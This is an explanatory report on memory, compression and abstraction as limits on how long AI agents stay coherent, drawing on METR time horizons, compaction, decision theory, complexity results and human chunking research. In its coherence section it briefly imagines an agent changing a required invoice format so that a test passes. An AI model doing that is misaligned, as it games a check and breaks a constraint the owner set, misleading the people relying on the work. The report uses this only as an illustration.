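# Working memory, compression and abstraction as limits on how long AI agents stay coherent

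## Why longer tasks might need more memory or better abstraction

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, then the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Agents now finish some programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, but they still fail more often as the jobs get longer, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that a long job produces more information than the model can take in at once. Another is that the model needs better abstractions, which are reusable concepts, procedures or pieces of code that stand for many details, so that it can use them without recalling each detail. Several other explanations have little to do with memory or abstraction.

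### What piles up while an agent works

Suppose an agent needs 400 steps to repair an invoicing program that has several hundred files and has started to fail its automated tests. The owner's one condition is that the program must keep saving invoices in the same format, because other companies' software reads them.

A language model keeps no record of its own between requests, so the software around it (the harness) resends the whole record at every step. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by the developers of the coding agent Pi, describes the sequence. Each request starts with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, followed by the user's message. The model answers with a tool call. The harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the end of the record, and sends everything back, so the record grows with each round.

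The record has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. If each step of the invoicing repair adds 1,500 tokens, mostly source code and test output, then 400 steps produce 600,000 tokens. A 200,000-token window would overflow around step 130, and requests to the model would fail from then on.

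Starting a fresh conversation would get around the limit but lose every decision made so far. Most coding agents instead use compaction, which replaces the accumulated history with a summary. Pi sends the older part of the record to a model with separate instructions to write a summary with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions. It keeps the latest 20,000 tokens word for word, or roughly 5 to 20 turns of conversation. Earendil likens a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next. In both, a lot depends on what the writer leaves out. For example, the summary at step 130 of the invoicing repair might preserve the condition about the file format but omit that a promising fix to the tax calculation failed at step 90. The agent might then try that fix again at step 250.

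Agents can also use external memory, such as files, notes or databases that they write to and read from outside the context window. The invoicing program already serves as one, since the agent can reopen any source file. But the source files do not record which fixes failed or why an odd-looking line has to stay. The agent can write that in a notes file, but this helps only if it later opens the file.

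In this report, coherence means keeping actions consistent with the goal, the constraints and the true state of the work throughout a task. An agent that retries the failed tax fix has lost track of the state of the work, and one that changes the invoice format at step 310 to make a test pass has lost track of a constraint. Both can happen while the relevant text is still in the context window, because a model's effective context, the amount of text it can use well, may be much smaller than the window.

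### Measuring the length of a task in human time

Most of the evidence on the length of tasks that agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts at 170 tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. The easiest tasks take seconds, like picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing stock trades so that it runs about 30 times faster took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts.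 Co-author David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average.

The model then attempts the same tasks, several times each, and a program scores the results. The last step is a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, METR fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of human completion time. One way to write that curve is

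p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability are roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which puts k at about 0.86. So an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete about 35% of two-hour tasks. Success declines gradually as tasks lengthen, with no length at which agents suddenly fall apart.

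Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. Time horizons therefore do not measure how long an agent can run before it loses coherence, a common confusion that a commenter corrected in the forum thread *t14n's shortform*. A model could stay coherent for weeks and still fail a ten-minute task that requires something it never learned. Time horizons are indirect evidence about coherence, and any argument from one to the other needs an extra premise.

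Memory is a plausible limit because of how METR defines a single long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The invoicing repair is one example. However, METR's test suite mostly measures work that a newcomer to a project could do, so it relies more on memory of what has happened during the task than on memory of the project's past. Knowledge of a project can make a large difference in other work. When Kwa and colleagues looked at fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

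Human completion time is also a rough measure of task difficulty. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing people could shift a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Fithian (2026) found a deeper problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by dropping the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose nearly linearly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

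The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

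### Two ways to double the length

In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter offered a short argument about what such growth requires. Imagine an AI that can do a task of one hour. To stay coherent over two hours, it could use twice as much working memory, or it could compress the work into a higher level of abstraction. "Working memory" here meant the amount of information a model can process at once. The commenter took that to depend on the length of the context and also on the width of the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model carries from layer to layer for each token. (The commenter also suspected that every mind has a maximum height of abstraction, a separate claim that the doubling argument can do without.)

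Suppose later steps of a task depend on an amount N of earlier material. The agent can compress this material by a factor c without losing what matters, and can use an amount W at once. The argument assumes that the agent stays coherent as long as N/c is no larger than W. If doubling a task's length doubles N, the agent needs twice the W, twice the c, or a mixture, such as about 1.4 times as much of each. Because the limit depends on the product of memory (W) and abstraction (c), evidence that improving one helps is not evidence that improving the other wouldn't.

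N may not double when the task does. Most of the 600,000 tokens in the invoicing repair are test output that no later step will need. If later steps need only a dozen constraints and failed fixes, the agent could continue for a very long time with its current W and c, provided it keeps the right dozen. But N could also grow faster than the task. If every new fix might clash with every earlier one, 20 fixes give 190 pairs to keep track of and 40 fixes give 780. We can't tell which case applies to a task from human hours alone.

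Still, the two hypotheses make different predictions, and researchers can test them by changing one thing at a time.

Enlarging the context window should help agents if memory is the limit, mainly on tasks whose records used to overflow it, but should help very little if abstraction is the limit. In the latter case, an agent would have all 600,000 tokens in context and still treat forty failing tests as forty problems, when one wrong assumption about rounding caused them all. Little or no improvement would be hard to interpret, however, because a larger window may not increase the effective context and does not widen the residual stream.

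Suppose they keep the same context window and summarise the history. If memory is the limit, an agent working from a summary should at best match an agent with room for the full record. If abstraction is the limit, a good summary could work better than the full record, because it would state the rounding problem once, in a form the model can reason with. But the model usually writes its own summary, and a model that is bad at abstraction will write a bad one. Its failure will then look just like the loss of needed detail. Summaries written by an expert or a stronger model would help separate the two explanations.

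The most informative change might be to give the agent ready-made abstractions, such as a tested function that does all the rounding and a one-page description of how the program's parts fit together. If abstraction is the bottleneck, this should help a great deal, even on tasks that don't come close to filling the context window. If memory is the bottleneck, it should help only by saving tokens, so the benefit should disappear if an experimenter pads the record with enough irrelevant text to cancel the saving.

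### Rival explanations

Models might fail on long tasks for reasons other than limited memory or poor abstraction. The essay *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, by a co-author of METR's original paper, gives five. Its author thinks it is fairly clear that models have historically struggled with long tasks because developers train them on fewer long tasks than short ones, which are easier to make and cheaper to train on. It is still unclear which property of long tasks makes these models fail.

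The most popular explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks is random error. An agent that gets each step right with a probability of 99.8% has about a 45% chance of completing 400 steps without an error, and about a 20% chance of completing 800, even if it forgets nothing. The essay's author accepts this as part of the explanation but warns against the simple version, which assumes that the number of steps is proportional to human time and that the risk per step never changes. Agents' measured failure rate falls as a task goes on, and the fitted curve is consistent with that. If the risk were constant, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, but the curve implies about 35%.

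Other data from METR count against pure chance. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over 2 hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each run had even odds of success, all six would succeed on only about 1 task in 64. Most of these outcomes therefore depend on something about the particular task.

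Longer tasks might require more specialized expertise. Many of METR's longer tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems that require knowledge that is hard to get from a web search. In the AXRP episode, Rein said that one of them, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise than on long chains of action. According to the essay, expertise probably doesn't explain much of METR's results, because models seem to have plenty of it in these fields, but it is a more plausible explanation for large jobs elsewhere.

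Longer tasks might instead need better judgment. A one-minute programming task is often a ten-line function that either works or does not. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month-long one involves talking to the people who will use the result and writing code that others can maintain. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are stronger evidence that models have weak judgment than that longer tasks require more of it. Scoring an argument need not take long, and a program can check the answers to METR's long tasks, even if judgment helps in reaching them.

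A fourth possibility is that long tasks are unlike the ones a model was trained on, which were probably far shorter than a 16-hour job that runs to tens of millions of tokens, much of it text the model itself produced. The model may be less competent at such long tasks. It may also suffer from self-conditioning, a tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, as if continuing the work of an agent that makes such mistakes. The essay's author expects simple versions of this account to fail too. If self-conditioning matters, a larger context window could do harm by keeping mistakes that compaction would have removed.

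The last of the five, which the author considers neglected, is that long tasks demand better management of time and resources. To get the best result from a machine learning experiment in eight hours, an agent must decide how to use the remaining time and computing power. Models often misjudge how long their own actions take and persist with a failing approach when they should switch. The agent in the invoicing example could remember every detail of the repair and still spend 200 steps on the wrong module.

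Readers of the essay added context management to the list, which brings the question back toward memory. One commenter argued that developers train models on tasks that fit inside a single context window, so training doesn't reward models for learning what to write down and what to drop, whereas people who do long work learn to take notes. On this view, the window may already be big enough, but the agent lacks skill in using it. Another comment, under *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, named the ability to break a problem into subgoals. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, take that idea furthest. They propose that today's models are already good enough for the next leap in capability, and that people get too little out of them because they use individual model calls badly. They suggest having models split up tasks and manage the pieces themselves.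 For the invoicing repair, that could mean one call per module, each with its own short record, and a coordinating call that receives only the results. The same model with the same window should then manage longer repairs, unless the fault runs across modules and no single call covers enough of it.

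## What theory says about long tasks and limited memory

A coordinating call that receives only the results from each module can work only if those results contain everything that later decisions depend on. Research in decision theory and computer science suggests that the memory a task needs depends less on its length than on how many details stay relevant and how much time the agent has to look things up or work them out again.

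### What an agent has to remember

An agent's history h is every action it has taken and every observation it has received. A summary σ(h) is sufficient if it preserves the optimal policy, meaning that an agent that chooses its actions from σ(h) alone can expect as much reward as the best possible agent that sees all of h.

It is tempting to conclude that the agent need only remember what affects its next action. But in the invoicing repair, the best action at step 91 might be to open the export module, whether or not the tax fix failed at step 90. A summary that left out the failure would do no harm at step 91 and a lot of harm at step 250. An agent that discards its history therefore needs a summary that it can keep up to date using only the old summary, the latest action a and the latest observation o:

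σ(h, a, o) = U(σ(h), a, o)

where U is a fixed updating rule. If a summary has this property and always determines the best next action, the agent can throw the history away.

The standard example is the belief state. In a partially observed decision problem, the world is in some state s that the agent cannot see directly. Each action may change the state, and each observation gives a clue to it. The belief state is the probability of every possible state given the history, b(s) = P(s | h). Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, cite a 1998 result by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues that this belief is a sufficient statistic for making decisions. The agent updates it with Bayes' rule:

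b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over every state s the world might have been in before the action, and gives where the action would have taken the world. The first factor then gives more weight to the states that best predict what the agent saw.

Suppose the fault in the invoicing program is equally likely to be in any of four modules. The agent runs a test of the tax module that would fail 80% of the time if the fault were there and would always pass otherwise. The test passes, so the probability that the fault is in the tax module drops from 25% to about 6%, and the probability for each of the other three rises to about 31%. Even if the test printed 3,000 lines, those four probabilities contain everything it revealed about where the fault is.

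But a sufficient summary can still be long. With 40 yes-or-no unknowns, there are over a trillion possible states, each with its own probability. Forty probabilities are enough if the unknowns are independent, but they often aren't in a program where one fault can cause another. The belief state also covers parts of the world that are irrelevant to the goal. Agents therefore have to approximate it. Luo and colleagues have a language model keep a written estimate of the facts relevant to the task, along with lists of what it still has to learn and do. This outperformed other ways of managing history in their tests. However, the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to such text. A model can write that a microwave is both open and closed, which Bayes' rule would never produce if applied correctly.

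### Trading detail for reward

Most practical summaries lose something, so the agent has to decide which losses it can afford. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication, asks how few bits can describe a signal if the receiver tolerates a certain amount of error. David Abel and co-authors applied it to decisions in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (2019), treating an abstraction as a lossy compression of the agent's situation. Written for histories, the idea is to choose the summary z that minimises

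I(h; z) + β × average of [V(h) − V(z)]

Here I(h; z) is the number of bits the summary carries about the history. V(h) is the reward an ideal agent can expect with the full history, and V(z) is the reward it can expect with only the summary. β sets how many more bits the agent will keep in the summary to avoid losing one unit of reward.

For example, suppose an agent has found which of eight modules contains a fault and will have to go back to it later. Three bits are enough to name the module, so the agent opens only one. If it keeps two bits, it can narrow the fault to two modules and opens 1.5 on average. With one bit it opens 2.5, and with none 4.5. The first bit saves two openings, the second saves one and the third saves half. If a bit is worth keeping only when it saves more than three-quarters of an opening, the agent should keep two.

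The doubling argument assumed that an agent can compress its material by some factor c without losing what matters. There is no single c on the rate-distortion view, because how far the material can be compressed depends on the task and on how much loss is acceptable. An agent looking for a rounding error might be able to compress a test log a thousandfold, while one that has to audit every invoice might hardly be able to compress the same log at all.

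Lost reward is hard to calculate, so Abel and co-authors penalised the difference between an expert's choices and those of an agent that sees only the compressed state. That difference sets an upper bound on the lost reward. But the method needs an expert to imitate, so it can't help an agent decide what to keep during a task that nobody has done before.

In the formula, a summary can at best match the full history, because an ideal agent can ignore what it doesn't need. Real agents have limited computation. Mark Ho and co-authors argued in *The Value of Abstraction* (2019), a review of reinforcement learning research, that good abstractions guide exploration, help an agent generalise and reduce the computation needed for planning. If a language model does better with a summary than with the full record, it is failing to use the information well, since the record contains everything in the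 summary.

### Summaries of summaries

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, so the full record is a million tokens long. After every ten steps, the agent replaces them with one summary of 1,000 tokens. After every ten of those summaries, it replaces them with a broader one of the same length, and so on. By the end of the task, the whole record has passed through three levels of summary. The agent holds at most about 30,000 tokens at once, made up of ten recent steps, ten summaries of ten steps each and ten summaries of a hundred steps each.

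In general, the active record is about 10 × 1,000 × log₁₀(number of steps) tokens. A million steps would need about 60,000 tokens, and doubling the length of a task adds only about 3,000. The agent never has to combine more than ten items into one summary. If the summaries keep what later steps need, an agent could work for twice as long with almost the same memory and no more skill at summarising.

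Summaries lose information, though. If each rewriting keeps a needed fact with probability 0.98, a fact from the first step survives three levels of summary with probability 0.98³, or 94%. If the agent instead keeps one running summary and rewrites it every ten steps, the fact has to survive 100 rewritings, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. To match 94%, each of those rewritings would have to keep the fact with a probability of about 99.94%.

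Ordinary compaction resembles the running summary, because the second compaction works on a history that begins with the first summary. In a 200,000-token window, the 600,000-token invoicing repair would need only about three compactions, while an 18-million-token job would need about a hundred. In a million-token window, the longer job would need about 18, and the fact from the first stretch would have about a 70% chance of surviving. So more memory can help even an agent that relies on summaries, because the agent rewrites them less often.

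These figures assume that each rewriting is independent and equally likely to lose a fact. In practice, a fact that makes it into the first summary as a clear rule will probably make it into the next, which would put the running summary's true figure above 13%. Software can also copy some facts word for word every time. This would preserve the condition about the invoice format, which the owner stated at the start, but not a failed fix that nobody yet knows will matter.

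A summary's length also limits how many facts it can hold, however carefully it is written. A third-level summary has 1,000 tokens to cover 1,000 steps. If every step produced a 20-token fact that some later step needs, the summary could hold only 50 of the 1,000 facts. Memory can grow with the logarithm of a task's length only if the number of facts worth keeping grows just as slowly.

### Acting in larger units

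An agent can also shorten its record by making decisions in larger units. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, 1999) gives the standard account and calls these units options. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In the invoicing repair, "reproduce the bug" could be an option that can start whenever a test fails and ends when the agent has a short script that triggers the failure.

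If each option takes about 20 steps, a 400-step repair becomes 20 choices. With five alternatives at each choice, the number of possible plans falls from 5⁴⁰⁰, a number with 280 digits, to about 95 trillion. The agent needs the details of an option only while it runs and can then keep just the outcome. Sutton and co-authors showed that choosing among a fixed set of options is a known kind of decision problem, so existing methods for planning and learning apply.

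A plan built only from options may miss the best course of action if that course requires stopping partway through an option. Sutton and co-authors proved that an agent does at least as well if it can interrupt an option whenever continuing looks worse than switching. But to notice when to switch, the agent has to keep checking the larger plan while it works on the details, which reduces the saving from using options.

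The framework also leaves open where good options come from. *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost* (Correa et al., 2023) proposes that people pick subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the route much longer. In an experiment with 806 people and 30 small networks of connected places, this account fitted people's choices better than two rival theories. A simpler rule fitted best, which was that people choose places that many of the shortest routes pass through. In a software repair, a working test suite might be such a place, since most ways of finishing the job go through it. But each network had only eight places, and an agent in an unfamiliar program has to find such places while it works.

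### Working things out again

Agents can make up for a small memory by taking more time. For instance, an agent can check 40 fixes for clashes by reading two at a time from a file until it has compared every pair.

Complexity theory has a far more general result of this kind, about the multitape Turing machine. This is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes, moving one cell at a time on each. Such a machine might fill about t cells in t steps. Since the 1970s, the best general method had needed about t / log t cells for the same computation. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about √(t log t) cells are always enough. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the requirement from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million.

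The proof first divides the computation's t steps into blocks of b steps. A tape head can move at most b cells during a block, so each block uses only a few nearby stretches of tape, and its result depends on the results of a small, fixed number of earlier blocks. Computing the last block therefore requires the results of the blocks it depends on, which require the results of the blocks they depend on, and so on back to the input. These dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high, with about b bits to compute at each node.

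Williams evaluates the tree with an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It reuses one workspace for all the levels by adding new values on top of data still in use and cancelling them out later. This takes about b + (t/b) log b bits of memory, which is smallest when b is close to √(t log t). The obvious method, which keeps b bits at every level, takes t bits and so saves no memory.

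The method saves memory but takes much more time, because it computes the same blocks repeatedly. According to Williams, even a single evaluation at one point of the tree takes time exponential in b. A variant in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) has a total running time exponential in √t, but it also borrows a great deal of memory that already holds other data and must restore that data afterwards. Ignoring constants, a million-step computation would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could run an agent this way.

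The theorem still matters here because it shows that the memory a computation needs is not simply proportional to its length. It applies to every computation on these machines, including ones with no pattern to exploit. Williams also shows that some problems solvable with only s cells of memory take nearly s² steps. A machine with little memory can therefore do long computations. With s bits of memory and a fixed input, it can take up to 2ˢ steps before it returns to an earlier configuration and starts to loop.

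But agents differ from these machines in ways that affect the proof. Williams's method can recompute anything because the original input stays readable and every rerun gives the same result. An agent often can't rerun its past, because it has overwritten the file or a user has moved on. Its model also usually picks words partly at random. Ben Daniel (2026) explains in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* that Williams's argument does not cover machines that use random numbers, because they would have to use the same numbers at every recomputation. He proves a weaker bound of about t / √(log t) for such machines. For a trillion steps, that is roughly a sixfold memory saving, compared with about 160,000-fold for Williams's theorem. A developer could make the model's choices repeatable by fixing the seed of its random number generator, but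 that would not make the outside world repeatable.

Agents can also jump straight to any file, while a tape head moves one cell at a time. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) notes that the theorem covers random-access machines only if the order in which they consult memory is fixed in advance, but an agent's next file usually depends on what it found in the last one. A tape machine can imitate a random-access machine, but the known methods take about t² steps, so the theorem's square-root bound comes back to about t and saves no memory. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles*, give strong evidence that this slowdown is close to unavoidable. Simulating the machine on tapes is therefore unlikely to help, though a direct method may still exist. Williams (2026), in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, announced forthcoming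 work with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond multitape machines.

### Erasing finished reasoning

A language model can save memory much more efficiently by writing down a result and deleting the work behind it. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) studied what transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can do this way. Models normally reason by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and every step stays in the context. PENCIL adds three markers. One opens a piece of reasoning, another separates the reasoning from its answer, and a third closes the passage. When the closing marker appears, ordinary software deletes the reasoning and the markers and leaves the answer in place. Passages can be nested, like function calls in a program.

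Yang and colleagues proved that for any Turing machine there is a fixed-size transformer that can imitate it using this kind of erasure. If the machine takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, the transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T and needs a context proportional to S. With an ordinary chain of thought, the context would have to grow with T.

The proof relies on what the paper calls a state function, which shortens the text so far. Like the sufficient summary described earlier, the shortened text leads to the same next token, and the model can update it without the original. Rewriting the state after every step would add, for example, 1,000 tokens per step if the state were 1,000 tokens long. The model instead waits until its text is twice as long as the state, then writes a fresh copy of the state and deletes the rest. It would then rewrite the 1,000-token state about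 once every 1,000 steps, so the total amount of writing only doubles.

This requires every rewriting to be exact. A computation of a million steps with a 1,000-token state involves about 1,000 rewritings, and if each had a 98% chance of preserving a given fact, a fact from the beginning would have almost no chance of surviving them all. The theorem also shows only that suitable network weights exist, not that training would find them. Yang and colleagues constructed the weights by hand, using a special programming language.

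Their experiments show that training can find something similar for small puzzles. In one puzzle, SAT, the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. With ten variables and a 2,048-token window, a small transformer with an ordinary chain of thought got 50% right, no better than guessing, while one with erasure got 100%. On a logic puzzle about the owners of five houses, erasure raised the score from 25% to 97% and cut the longest context from about 151,000 tokens to 3,335.

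The researchers generated the training examples by running known algorithms that put the markers in the right places, so the models did not have to discover what to erase. The results are good evidence that a small window is enough when someone supplies the right decomposition, but they don't show whether a model can find one itself. In software repair, it is often unclear when a line of reasoning is finished. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's past reasoning becomes easier to replace once its results are in code, files or feedback. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasure with an external memory that the model can consult.

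Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods with no limit on context, using puzzles small enough for both to solve. The model with erasure still learned faster for the same amount of computation. This is partly because short contexts take less computation to process, so the result isn't clear evidence that erasure improves the reasoning itself.

In theory, erasure gives a model a considerable advantage on large problems. If the context can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, a model with erasure can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. An ordinary chain of thought can solve only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is smaller. The paper also concluded that even SAT would need exponentially long chains of thought, but this assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ben Daniel notes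 that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic posted faster algorithms that, if correct, refute that hypothesis. The comparison between PSPACE and P does not depend on the hypothesis.

### Details that cannot be compressed

For some tasks, no short summary of the past holds everything the agent needs. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 random ten-digit reference numbers and may later have to supply any of them. The list contains about 33,000 bits of information. If the agent's memory has fewer bits than that, at least two different lists must leave it in the same state. When asked for a number that differs between those lists, the agent will be wrong for at least one of them. Better abstraction cannot help, because random numbers have no pattern to capture.

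Neither Williams's theorem nor PENCIL contradicts this. Williams's machine can reread its input at any time, and the input doesn't count towards its memory. PENCIL's context has to hold whatever the computation still needs, so it saves no space when the computation needs the whole list. But if the agent leaves the list in a file, it only has to remember where the file is and look up one number at a time, so incompressible detail takes up storage but very little of the context window.

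This works when the agent knows there is something to look up. Suppose a file lists 50 of the invoicing program's customers who have exceptions to the usual format. An agent that has forgotten the exceptions exist has no reason to open the file. If all 50 customers are in Spain, one line in the summary is enough to remind the agent to check the file when it deals with a customer there. If they have nothing in common, the agent must either keep all 50 names in the summary or check the file for every customer.

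## How people handle long tasks with a small working memory

People also repair programs with hundreds of files, though they can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once, in what psychologists call working memory or short-term memory. Since people can still finish jobs that last months, a large working memory can't be necessary for long work. They rely mostly on learned patterns instead, which take a long time to acquire.

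### Seven items or four

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) reviewed measurements of memory span, the longest list a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. Miller first supposed that memory holds a fixed amount of information. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits holds about 23 bits. People should then be able to repeat 23 binary digits, but only two or three words picked at random from a list of 1,000, because each word carries about 10 bits.

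The actual spans were about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, and five words, which carry 50. The information varied more than fivefold, while the number of items varied less than twofold. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, which are groups of items that memory treats as one because they match a known pattern. A familiar word, for example, is one chunk although it contains several sounds.

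People can therefore hold more by learning bigger chunks. Miller described a test by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. After five or ten minutes of study their spans grew, but by less than expected, apparently because they missed the next group while still translating the last. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could remember 12 octal digits (0 to 7), so with three binary digits in each he could repeat 36 binary digits. With groups of four and five, he could repeat only about 40.

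Miller's estimate of seven chunks is probably too high. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) argued that people rehearse and group the items in ordinary span tests, so the tests don't show how many chunks they hold. Cowan collected experiments that prevent this, for instance by making people repeat one word aloud while the list plays, or by showing too many items too briefly to group. The limit then averages about four chunks, and ranges from three to five. Miller didn't mind the lower figure, and wrote in emails reproduced in Cowan's *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015) that he had suspected even in the 1950s that people reached seven by combining the start of the list, which they had rehearsed, with the end, which was still echoing in memory.

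Four is an average, and the number varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people recall about eight digits and six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. The number also depends on the scoring and on whether people can rehearse. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Zhijian Chen and Nelson Cowan in which people had learned some words in pairs. Four pairs were as hard to recall as eight single words when people could rehearse and had to get the order exactly right. Without rehearsal, they recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a word or a pair. Researchers still dispute whether memory has a fixed number of places or a resource that people can spread thinly over many items.

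### Whether a chunk really saves room

"Chunk" is often loosely defined, so any good score can be explained by saying that the person used large chunks. *What's magic about magic numbers?* (Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman, 2012) defines a chunk more strictly, as one unit in the shortest possible code for the material. Mathy and Feldman gave people lists of digits that contained regular runs. The list 2 3 4 5 9 8 7, for example, has seven digits but only two runs. Span depended on the number of distinct runs and was three or four. That was equivalent to about seven digits of ordinary compressibility, which would explain how Miller's estimate of seven and Cowan's of four could describe the same limit.

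People can find such patterns on first sight, but more easily when the items arrive in a convenient order. In *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression* (Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy, 2016), 67 students saw sequences of shapes that varied in size and colour. Their memory span was about three when the sequence had no structure and rose steadily as structure increased. It was highest when similar objects came in an order that made the rule easy to see. This is a reason to care about the order of an agent's records as well as their length, because forty test failures sorted by cause are easier to compress than the same forty in the order they occurred.

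Another explanation of why familiar material is easier to remember is that memory stores every item in full, without compression, and then uses long-term knowledge to repair the traces that have faded. Repair would help people remember only the familiar items, whereas compression would also free room for the rest of the list. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) reports six experiments whose results suggested repair when people had learned pairs of words and compression when they had learned triples. The drawbacks of recoding seem to outweigh the benefit when a chunk holds only two words.

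When repair goes wrong, it typically replaces something unusual with something common. People who hear "lisp" sometimes report "list". In the invoicing repair, the same mistake would be to forget a customer's exception and fill in the standard format.

A chunk in working memory may be a label for material stored in long-term memory rather than a compressed copy of that material. Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, proposed that someone who sees red, white and blue can keep the label "American flag" and retrieve the colours from long-term memory when needed. This retrieval should take time, and people did answer more slowly when the material had a learned pattern. The benefit of the pattern vanished when they had to answer within about a second.

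### What chess masters remember

The best-known evidence that expertise works through chunks comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions from real games to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master put 16 back correctly from memory, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they shuffled the pieces, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

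So the master's working memory was no larger than anyone else's. Chase and Simon calculated that a master who can place 20 or more pieces using about five chunks must have four or five pieces in each. They proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, much as Huang and Awh did 45 years later. They also cited Adriaan de Groot's finding that masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. The patterns that save memory seem to bring good moves to mind as well. That makes it hard to separate abstraction from judgment, and poor judgment is one of the rival explanations for why agents fail at long tasks.

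The result for shuffled boards was slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all but the 1973 study, which had only three players. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points above another, enough to score about 90% in a match between them, recalls on average one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one.

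Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended this to music, sport, programming and other fields. Across 28 samples, the correlation between skill and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies with weak results. It was 0.36 for programmers who read a program's lines in random order. Experts probably recall more because a few small patterns survive scrambling by chance and experts know more of them. This advantage is evidence against theories that expertise consists only of grasping the whole, since they predict that experts would recall a meaningless board or program no better than novices.

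### From 7 digits to 79

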